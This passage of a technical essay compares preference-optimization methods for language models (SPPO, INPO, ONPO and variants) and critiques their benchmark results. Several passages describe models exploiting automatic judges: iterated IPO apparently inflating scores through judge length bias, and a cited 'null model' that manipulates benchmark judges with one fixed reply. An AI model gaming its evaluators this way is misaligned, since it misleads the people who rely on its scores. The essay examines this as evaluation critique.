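and the best reward is $p_t(y)-\tfrac12$. SPPO fits their framework better than INPO does, because the weights they give a response as preferred and as rejected, $p_t(y)$ and $1-p_t(y)$, sum to one. But this optimum treats the reward of each response as free. The rewards come from a policy whose probabilities must sum to one, and they can't all take the values the formula asks for.

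### What the constant costs

SPPO's constant, $1/(2\eta)$, is exact only if all responses tie, in which case there is nothing to learn. Otherwise, $\log Z > 1/(2\eta)$, as in the earlier calculation for mirror descent without a reference policy, so SPPO's targets imply probabilities that sum to more than one.

The three-response example with current probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ shows how much this matters. The last two columns give the new probability of $c$, assuming exact win rates and unlimited data. INPO with $\tau = 0$ reproduces the exact step.

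| $\eta$ | Step size $1/\eta$ | Total probability implied by SPPO's targets | $c$ after the exact step | $c$ after SPPO's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.005 | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.62 | 75.2% | 65.4% |

The error is too small to see with small steps, but with larger ones SPPO undershoots, as expected from the extra penalty. The error doesn't move the equilibrium, because SPPO's policy stays unchanged only if all its responses tie, which is also true of the exact update.

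The published step size is 1,000, or $\eta = 0.001$. Wu and colleagues calculate $\log Z$ for two extreme kinds of preference. If a coin flip decides the preference between each pair of responses, all win rates approach one half as the number of responses grows, and $\log Z$ is 500, the constant they use. If the responses have a strict ranking, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

$$\log Z = \log\frac{e^{1000}-1}{1000} \approx 993.$$

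"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" sets the constant to 500 because irregular human preferences are part of its motivation, and it suggests tuning the value. But the update does nothing when every preference is a coin flip, so that is an odd case to use for choosing the constant. Under a strict ranking, the exact update makes a response more likely only if it beats more than 99.3% of the current policy's responses, whereas SPPO's targets would make every response above the median more likely.

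No policy can raise the log-probabilities of more than a tiny fraction of the current policy's responses by the amounts SPPO's targets require. The probabilities of any policy $\pi$ sum to at most one over the responses that the current policy $\pi_t$ can produce, so $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)] \le 1$. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $e^{-m}$ of responses sampled from $\pi_t$ can gain $m$ nats or more. For a gain of 5 nats, that is about one response in 150, and SPPO's target for a response with a 60% win rate is 100 nats. A network could still reach such targets on its training samples by memorizing them, but not on fresh samples.

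Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the averaged policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. The theorem applies to the loss with the true $\log Z$ and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, and, like INPO's theorems, it doesn't cover the published runs.

### When both responses become less likely

SPPO gives each response its own target, positive for a winner and negative for a loser. Wu and colleagues chose this because, with one pair per prompt, a pairwise loss can reach its target while both responses lose probability. In support, they cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses but barely changes that of preferred ones. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such measurements for SPPO or INPO.

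Suppose a policy made every response in a batch 100 times less likely and moved the freed probability to text that nobody has sampled. INPO's loss would stay the same, while by the batch identity SPPO's would rise by about 21 per response if $\bar a$ was zero before. INPO's reference term wouldn't penalize the shift, because the reference policy also enters the loss only through differences between responses.

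Some decline is correct, however, because the exact update itself lowers the average log-probability of the current policy's samples by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1})$, which is 0.48 nats in the example at $\eta = 0.1$. There, $a$ and $b$ both become less likely because their probability moves to $c$, even though the judge prefers $b$ to $a$ 90% of the time. A decline in both responses of a pair is a problem only if their probability moves to worse text.

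SPPO's safeguard is also weak at the published step size. If the judge ranks five responses with complete confidence, the best has a batch win rate of 0.9 and the worst 0.1, so their targets are $+400$ and $-400$ nats. If training has so far made both 10 nats less likely, SPPO pushes the best response up in proportion to 410 and the worst one down in proportion to 390. INPO would push both equally hard, so SPPO counteracts the decline only through this 5% imbalance.

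The most relevant experiment is Wu and colleagues' comparison of SPPO with iterated IPO, which is INPO without the reference term. Both methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the same prompts and judge. Wu and colleagues compared their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Round | SPPO | Length (characters) | Iterated IPO | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
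| 1 | 24.8 | 1,855 | 23.8 | 1,693 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 2,019 | 21.1 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 2,163 | 20.1 | 2,760 |

PairRM ranked iterated IPO's final model above SPPO's. Wu and colleagues suspect that iterated IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. SPPO's extra penalty may have limited this, but the experiment can't establish that, because they tuned the two methods separately and measured no log-probabilities. Their paper also gives iterated IPO's best score as 23.8% in the table but 25.45% in the text. Zhang and colleagues found INPO ahead of SPPO even at $\tau = 0$, so each group got better results with its own loss.

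### Does SPPO need accurate win rates?

INPO's developers object to SPPO mainly because it relies on estimated win rates. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to argue that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 queries. If anything, this figure is too low, since the inequality requires 185 queries for 95% confidence.

But SPPO doesn't need an accurate estimate for each response. Suppose the estimate is $p + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero. For a given response, the expected loss is

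$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(a-\frac{p+\varepsilon-\tfrac12}{\eta}\right)^2\right] = \left(a-\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\eta}\right)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\eta^2}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the noise doesn't change the minimizer. But it increases the variance of the gradients, so a developer needs more data to average it out.

INPO depends on the same averaging. With two responses and one preference judgment between them, the batch identity gives the winner a win rate of ¾ and the loser ¼, each based on a single opponent. If noisy win rates ruined training, they would harm INPO's basic algorithm more than SPPO.

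SPPO also gets more information from each comparison, because it uses PairRM's predicted probability. A 51% preference hardly changes SPPO's targets, whereas INPO counts it as a full win. INPO could use such probabilities too. For two independent samples, replacing the common target with $(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12)/\eta$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes the noise from the binary verdict.

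SPPO has two systematic errors. The first comes from comparing each response with itself, which pulls every estimated win rate toward one half, by 20% of the distance when there are five responses. This is harmless because it has the same effect as a smaller step. The second, more harmful error comes from selecting the best and worst responses in each batch. Suppose the judge follows a strict ranking with certainty, so that the best of five responses always gets a batch win rate of 0.9. A response that beats 60% of the current policy's responses is then the best in 13% of the batches that contain it and the worst in 2.6%. Its label averages 0.77 over the batches in which it is selected, although its true win rate is 0.60.

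Wu and colleagues dropped the other three responses to keep the comparison with earlier pairwise methods fair. Training on all five would remove the resulting selection bias without extra queries.

They also tested how much the precision of the win-rate estimates matters by computing them from the selected pair alone instead of all five responses. After three rounds, the length-adjusted score was 28.3% with the pair and 28.5% with all five. The unadjusted score was 28.2% with the pair and 31.0% with all five, and the pair-only model's answers were somewhat shorter. They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates. That is plausible, but they still used all five responses to choose the pair, so the test doesn't show that one comparison per prompt is enough.

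A target's precision also matters little if training never gets near it. Wu and colleagues planned a learning-rate schedule of 18 passes over the data, with warmup during the first tenth, but used the model saved after the first pass. If they applied the schedule as described, the learning rate had reached only 56% of its peak by then.

### Counting queries

In the published recipes, INPO's tournament does not use fewer queries than SPPO, although Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses for SPPO, which makes ten pairs, while INPO's tournament takes eleven comparisons. SPPO's judge was also much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter preference model that Zhang and colleagues used.

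For large batches, a tournament takes far fewer comparisons than judging all pairs. With 32 responses, it takes 47 instead of 496. This difference would matter a great deal if people were the judges. But SPPO's loss doesn't require all pairs, because comparing each response with one or two random opponents also gives unbiased, though noisier, estimates.

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score, and these scores determine every win rate in the batch. Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO only with a preference model, saying that it needs scores from one. The official code may require a preference model, but the SPPO loss can also use win rates computed from rewards.

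### Adding a reference policy to SPPO

INPO also differs from SPPO in having a reference term. SPPO's extra penalty can't replace this term because, like the step penalty in ONPO, it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total over many rounds.

One could give SPPO a reference term, as Liu and colleagues do in one version of COMAL, by replacing $\log\pi_t(y)$ in the loss with the weighted average of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $\log\pi_t(y)$. However, $\log Z$ then also includes the normalizing constant of the geometric mixture, which falls below one as the two policies move apart. In the three-response example, let $\pi_t$ be the policy after the exact step with $\eta = 0.1$. With $\tau/\eta = 1/3$, the unnormalized mixture sums to

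$$0.2^{1/3}\,0.041^{2/3} + 0.5^{1/3}\,0.207^{2/3} + 0.3^{1/3}\,0.752^{2/3} \approx 0.90.$$

If a response consisted of 300 independent tokens with these distributions, the sum would be $0.90^{300}$, which would change $\log Z$ by about 31 nats. The change depends on the prompt and the round, so no single constant can account for it.

Subtracting the batch average of the log-ratios from each one would solve the problem, because any constant then cancels. This turns SPPO into INPO applied to all pairs in the batch, by the batch identity, which also holds with a reference term.

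### S-SPPO and overconfident judges

Averaging can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found such a mistake in SPPO's training data. PairRM often assigns a large preference margin to two nearly identical responses. They found large margins even when the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) was above 0.9. SPPO then trains the model to make one response far more likely than the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the unstable training and falling scores they saw with SPPO to this.

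Their variant shrinks the targets for similar responses. With $S$ for the similarity of the selected best and worst response, set to zero if negative, the target becomes

$$(1-S)\,\frac{\hat p_t(y)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

Another term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses to stop them from collapsing into one. S-SPPO keeps SPPO's constant for $\log Z$. Chen and colleagues report a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for S-SPPO with Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues had reported 38.8% for SPPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

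Chen and colleagues prove that the adjusted preferences still define a constant-sum game. This is true if each pair's preference shrinks according to how similar its two responses are, because the two probabilities for the pair still sum to one. But their general formula for several responses multiplies a response's overall margin by one minus its average similarity to the others, and the resulting game may not be constant-sum.

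If the first of three responses always beats the other two, and those two are duplicates of each other, the win rates are 0.83, 0.33 and 0.33, counting self-comparisons as one half. If the first response has nothing in common with the duplicates, each duplicate has an average similarity of one half, so the formula raises its win rate to 0.42. The three win rates then average 0.56, although a policy's average win rate against itself should be 0.5. The version used in training has a similar problem, since it uses the similarity of one pair to adjust win rates against all the sampled responses.

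Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar quality. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in a single digit, and the judge should still strongly prefer the correct one.

INPO is at least as vulnerable to overconfident judges as SPPO, because it gives every pair the same target margin however similar the responses are. Multiplying that margin by $1-S$ would be easy, and the proof of Proposition 6 would still hold with $\tfrac12 + (1-S)\big(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\big)$ as the preference probability. The pairwise version of Chen and colleagues' proof would then apply directly, although the adjusted game would generally have a different Nash policy from the original game.

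## What the benchmark results show

At the start of a round, INPO and SPPO change the policy in nearly the same way, so they should get similar scores if everything else is equal. INPO scored much higher than SPPO in the first published comparison, but the gap was smaller in later ones.

### Three tests with GPT-4 as the judge

Zhang and colleagues evaluated INPO on the same three benchmarks as in the ablation. Researchers commonly used all three in 2024 for models with about 8 billion parameters. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with its own, and the score is a *length-controlled* win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard v0.1 consists of difficult, mostly technical questions, and the score is the plain win rate against an older GPT-4 model. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, spread over eight categories,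 and its ratings go up to 10.

The main experiment used the recipe described earlier, starting from the fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B model, with either of the two training judges.

| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
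| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

With the preference model, INPO leads SPPO by about four standard errors on AlpacaEval and about three on Arena-Hard, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the lead. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the small differences there are weak evidence.

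INPO also scores higher on AlpacaEval than much larger models, including LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct (34.4) and Claude 3 Opus (40.5). But Claude 3 Opus scores far higher than INPO on Arena-Hard (60.4) and MT-Bench (9.00). AlpacaEval probably rewards qualities that three rounds of preference training can improve, such as style, without making an 8B model a better assistant than Claude 3 Opus.

### Knowledge and reasoning

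Preference training can damage other abilities, so Zhang and colleagues also ran six academic benchmarks. The table gives the average scores, along with those from their ONPO paper, which used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model and replaced two of the six benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 55.5 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
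| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 57.8 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 54.4 |

In the first row, nearly all of INPO's improvement comes from three tests. Its score rose from 53.4 to 64.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It also rose from 73.4 to 80.8 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 35.2 to 41.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

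Zhang and colleagues see the higher averages of INPO and SPPO as evidence for general preferences. A lead of at most 1.2 points over iterative DPO is weak support for that conclusion, and iterative DPO had the best GSM8K score of the three methods.

The improvement also disappears when training starts from a model that has already been through RLHF. INPO mostly preserves what these models could already do, but some scores fall. When training starts from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the average score barely changes, but the IFEval score falls from 47.6 to 42.6. When it starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the GSM8K score falls from 49.5 to 46.3.

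### How much the scores mean

People might not notice a difference of a few points on AlpacaEval between two versions of the same model, both trained to satisfy an automatic judge. The usual argument for the benchmark is that its length-controlled scores rank models much as people do. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. That correlation is for a broad set of models, so we can't assume it holds for two such similar ones.

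A model can score higher on these benchmarks without giving better answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that replies to every question with the same text, designed to manipulate the judge. It scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. There is no sign of such manipulation in the INPO experiments. But ordinary training can still exploit the same weakness in milder ways, because it rewards whatever the training judge prefers, and the test judge may share some of those preferences.

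The best-known way to raise a benchmark score without improving the answers is to make them longer. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores here don't. A developer can also gain a few points by trying several settings and reporting the one with the best test score.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* calls GPT-4 Turbo, the original judge, "outdated" and uses GPT-5-mini instead. With the new judge and different evaluation software, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score falls from 30.9 in the INPO paper to 9.6, while its Arena-Hard score rises slightly, from 36.4 to 41.0. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the judge and the software are the same.

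Some of the new rankings are also hard to accept as measures of general quality. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B-it, a small model from 2024, scores 50.2 before any further training, while LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 29.4. On Arena-Hard, the order is reversed, with Gemma at 45.0 and LLaMA at 59.2. GPT-5 already scores 98.1 on Arena-Hard, which leaves almost no room to measure stronger models.

The tests can still help compare two training methods that start from the same model, but a higher score is weak evidence of better answers unless it holds across several tests and judges.

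### The lead over SPPO in five settings

Three papers compare INPO with SPPO, in five settings altogether. The table gives INPO's score minus SPPO's.

| Starting model | Paper that reports the runs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | INPO | +9.8 | +8.6 | +0.17 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | INPO | +2.6 | +4.6 | +0.01 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | ONPO | +5.7 | +4.1 | +0.05 |
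| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ONPO | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Multiplayer | +0.1 | +4.1 | +0.09 |

Only the Gemma comparison was run by another group. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* reports three rounds of training with a reward model as the judge, using the published settings for INPO and the official code for SPPO. INPO scored 56.1 on AlpacaEval to SPPO's 56.0, and 48.0 on Arena-Hard to SPPO's 43.9.

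INPO is ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This is reasonable evidence that it does at least as well as SPPO, even though the settings share test prompts and so aren't independent. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Apart from the two comparisons that start from the fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B model, no AlpacaEval lead is much larger than one standard error.

The first and third rows should come from nearly the same experiment, since the two papers have the same first author, starting model and preference model. But SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 32.8 in the first paper to 38.5 in the second, a change equal to INPO's lead over SPPO in the second paper. INPO's score moved only from 42.6 to 44.2, and iterative DPO's from 28.5 to 28.3.

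The number of training rounds may be one reason. The ONPO paper trained its own method for five rounds from this model, whereas the INPO paper used three, but the ONPO paper doesn't state how many rounds the competing methods had. If they also had five, the additional training helped SPPO much more than the others. In any case, 32.8 is not a good estimate of what SPPO can reach from this model.

On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues measured AlpacaEval scores of 41.8 for INPO and 39.2 for SPPO. INPO's lead of 2.6 points is about one standard error. Both scores are close to those from other sources, since *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* reports 41.5 for INPO and SPPO's developers had reported 38.8 for SPPO.

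Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains from this model to its earlier RLHF training, which may leave less to improve. That is plausible, but INPO still gained 17 points on AlpacaEval, so the methods still had plenty of room to differ. INPO reached about the same AlpacaEval score from both LLaMA models, whereas SPPO scored 6.4 points lower when it started from the weaker one. Perhaps SPPO improved too slowly to catch up in three rounds. Its higher score in the ONPO paper would fit this explanation if those runs were longer.

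The size of INPO's lead over SPPO may also depend on which method a paper is proposing. The lead averages 6.2 points on AlpacaEval and 6.6 on Arena-Hard in the INPO paper, but 2.7 and 3.0 in the other two papers, where both methods are baselines for something newer. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, which could explain the difference, but five comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

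### General preferences or a better training run?

INPO beat iterative DPO even with the Bradley-Terry judge, by 37.6 to 28.3 on AlpacaEval and 34.7 to 24.2 on Arena-Hard. That judge's preferences contain no cycles, so the ability to handle preferences that no reward can express, which motivated INPO, can't fully explain its scores.

If handling general preferences were important, INPO's lead over iterative DPO should grow when the judge is a preference model. The results are mixed:

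| Training judge | Lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Lead on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Preference model | 14.1 | 8.2 |

The lead grows by 4.8 points on one test and shrinks by 2.3 on the other. Each change is a difference between two differences, with a standard error of about 3.4 points on AlpacaEval and 4.2 on Arena-Hard, so neither is clear evidence that the lead changed.

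INPO scores higher with the preference model than with the reward model, by 5.0 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption is important. A simpler explanation is that the preference model is the more accurate judge. They note that it does better on RewardBench, a test of how well judges identify the better of two answers. A more accurate judge would help even if all preferences followed a strict ranking. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often the preference model's verdicts form cycles, which neither the INPO paper nor the ONPO paper reports.

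Several other differences between the runs could account for INPO's lead.

The most obvious explanation for INPO's lead is its loss. DPO's logistic loss pushes less as the margin between two responses grows, while INPO's squared loss keeps pushing toward a distant target. INPO may therefore move further from the starting model in the same number of gradient steps. This could explain its lead over iterative DPO but not over SPPO, whose targets are also distant. The pull toward the reference policy can't be the main cause, because INPO still clearly beat iterative DPO without it. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model would be a useful test.

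Tuning may also explain part of INPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $\eta$ for INPO, but for iterative DPO and SPPO they followed published code and mention no search. If all five values worked equally well and each AlpacaEval score had an independent error of 1.7 points, the best of the five scores would be about 2 points too high on average. The actual bias could be smaller or absent, because they don't say how they chose the best value and the errors would be correlated across runs that share the same prompts. Two points is small compared with the 9.8-point lead, but it is most of the lead when training starts from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The larger concern is that SPPO might also have improved with a search.

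The INPO paper also gives no response lengths. This omission matters because iterated IPO, a closely related method, produced much longer answers than SPPO in the comparison by SPPO's developers. If INPO's answers were also longer, its Arena-Hard lead would partly reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. Length affects the AlpacaEval lead less because that score is statistically corrected for it, but the correction can't remove every effect of a longer, more detailed style.

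Each score in the INPO paper comes from a single training run, so the standard errors don't include variation between runs. The change in SPPO's score suggests that this variation could be large.

### ONPO against INPO

ONPO, the optimistic variant, scored higher than INPO in most of its developers' tests:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
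| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |

Trained from the Mistral model, ONPO scores higher than INPO on all three tests, and its 7.5-point lead on AlpacaEval is about three standard errors. Trained from the LLaMA model, ONPO has a smaller lead on AlpacaEval, and INPO is slightly ahead on Arena-Hard.

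Zhang and colleagues say that the results agree with ONPO's faster convergence rate. But the theorem doesn't cover these runs, and ONPO may have done better simply because it trains twice on each round's pairs. After three batches of preference data, its final policy has had four successive updates, while INPO's has had three. If more training still helped at that point, ONPO would do better even if its forecast of the next opponent were worthless. Giving INPO a second pass over its last batch would have tested this.

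### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* starts from the concern that a model trained against a single opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. It generalizes the game to $n$ players, each of which tries to do well against all the others. The version closest to INPO uses the model's own earlier checkpoints as the other players and replaces INPO's log-ratio margin with

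$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)},$$

where the weights $\lambda_j$ determine how much each recent policy counts.

In practice, this changes less than the name suggests. Both responses in a pair still come from the current policy, so by the argument behind Proposition 6, a squared loss with a fixed target still measures win rates against the current policy alone. The earlier policies only change what the new policy must stay close to. With three players, the margin contains the current policy and the previous one. In the second round, that previous policy is the starting model, so the margin has the same form as INPO's. The two methods use different policies only in the third and final round.

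In the Gemma experiments, this method scored 57.3 on AlpacaEval, 52.3 on Arena-Hard and 7.03 on MT-Bench, while INPO scored 56.1, 48.0 and 6.95. The leads on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are about 0.5 and 1.3 standard errors. Starting from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, this method scored 42.9 on AlpacaEval and INPO scored 41.5.

The number of players seems to matter somewhat more. The AlpacaEval score was 53.3 with one player, 54.3 with two, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. But tuning may again explain the lead over INPO. The new method was tuned by grid search over the weights of two earlier policies and over $\eta$, while INPO used its published settings, which Zhang and colleagues had chosen for a different model.

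A second version of the method gives each player its own reward model, to imitate judges with different priorities. Its AlpacaEval scores ranged from 56.0 to 59.6 depending on the reward model, and its Arena-Hard scores were all above 50. This version has no convergence guarantee, because the players no longer compete under the same preferences.

INPO hardly changed Gemma's other abilities. Its average over seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense was 70.25, compared with 70.28 before training. On four mathematics and programming tests, the average rose from 46.6 to 47.1. The checkpoint-based multiplayer version reached 48.1, but most of its one-point lead over INPO comes from solving one problem in AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition in which INPO solved none.

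### The same margin for image models

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapted INPO to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. The probability of a finished image is too expensive to compute, so their method, Diff.-NPO, uses the model's error in predicting the noise as a substitute. It keeps INPO's log-ratio margin $h_t$ but puts it into DPO's loss:

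$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are now images and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With $\tau/\eta = 1$, this is DPO on fresh samples.

Hu and colleagues drop the squared loss because INPO's proof assumes the winner of each pair is random, whereas in their experiments, as in most practical ones, the winner is fixed. A scoring model ranks eight samples, and training uses the best and the worst.

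They are right that the proof fails here, but it fails because of the selection of the best and worst samples, not the fixed order. The proof allows a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair, since this only makes the preference probabilities 0 and 1. The logistic loss doesn't correct for the selection, and it also loses the connection to mirror descent because it fits log-odds.

The logistic loss may still work better in practice. Hu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 performed substantially worse when they switched to the squared loss. According to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt, the squared-loss version beat the original model on 54.8% of prompts, compared with 60.3% for the logistic version. But a squared loss needs a suitable target margin, so one comparison can't show that it is generally worse.

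The main comparison is with online DPO, on two image models and three sets of prompts. In all six cases, Diff.-NPO had the higher average win rate against the original model, by 1.5 to 5.0 percentage points. But the same five automatic scorers, including CLIP, selected the training pairs and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that Diff.-NPO raises these scores more than online DPO does, but people may or may not agree with the scores. It also doesn't test preferences that contain cycles, because the training judge ranks the eight images in each batch by their average position under the five scorers.

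Since online DPO is the special case $\tau/\eta = 1$, these gains come from measuring the margin partly against the previous policy. Hu and colleagues varied the ratio for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Higher is better for all five scorers:

| $\tau/\eta$ | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online DPO) | 21.26 | 27.79 | 34.62 | 0.686 | 5.750 |
| 8/9 | 21.40 | 27.92 | 34.59 | 0.800 | 5.785 |
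| 1/2 | 21.48 | 28.02 | 34.61 | 0.890 | 5.877 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 27.76 | 33.97 | 0.782 | 5.792 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 27.89 | 34.12 | 0.810 | 5.904 |

Four of the five scores go up again between ratios of 1/3 and 1/9, so the pattern is less tidy than the clear rise and fall the paper describes, with the best results in the middle. INPO's own ratio of 1/3 does worse than 1/2 on every scorer, which is a reason to tune the ratio instead of copying it. The main results for this model use 1/2, the strongest setting overall on these same test prompts, so they probably overstate its advantage a little.
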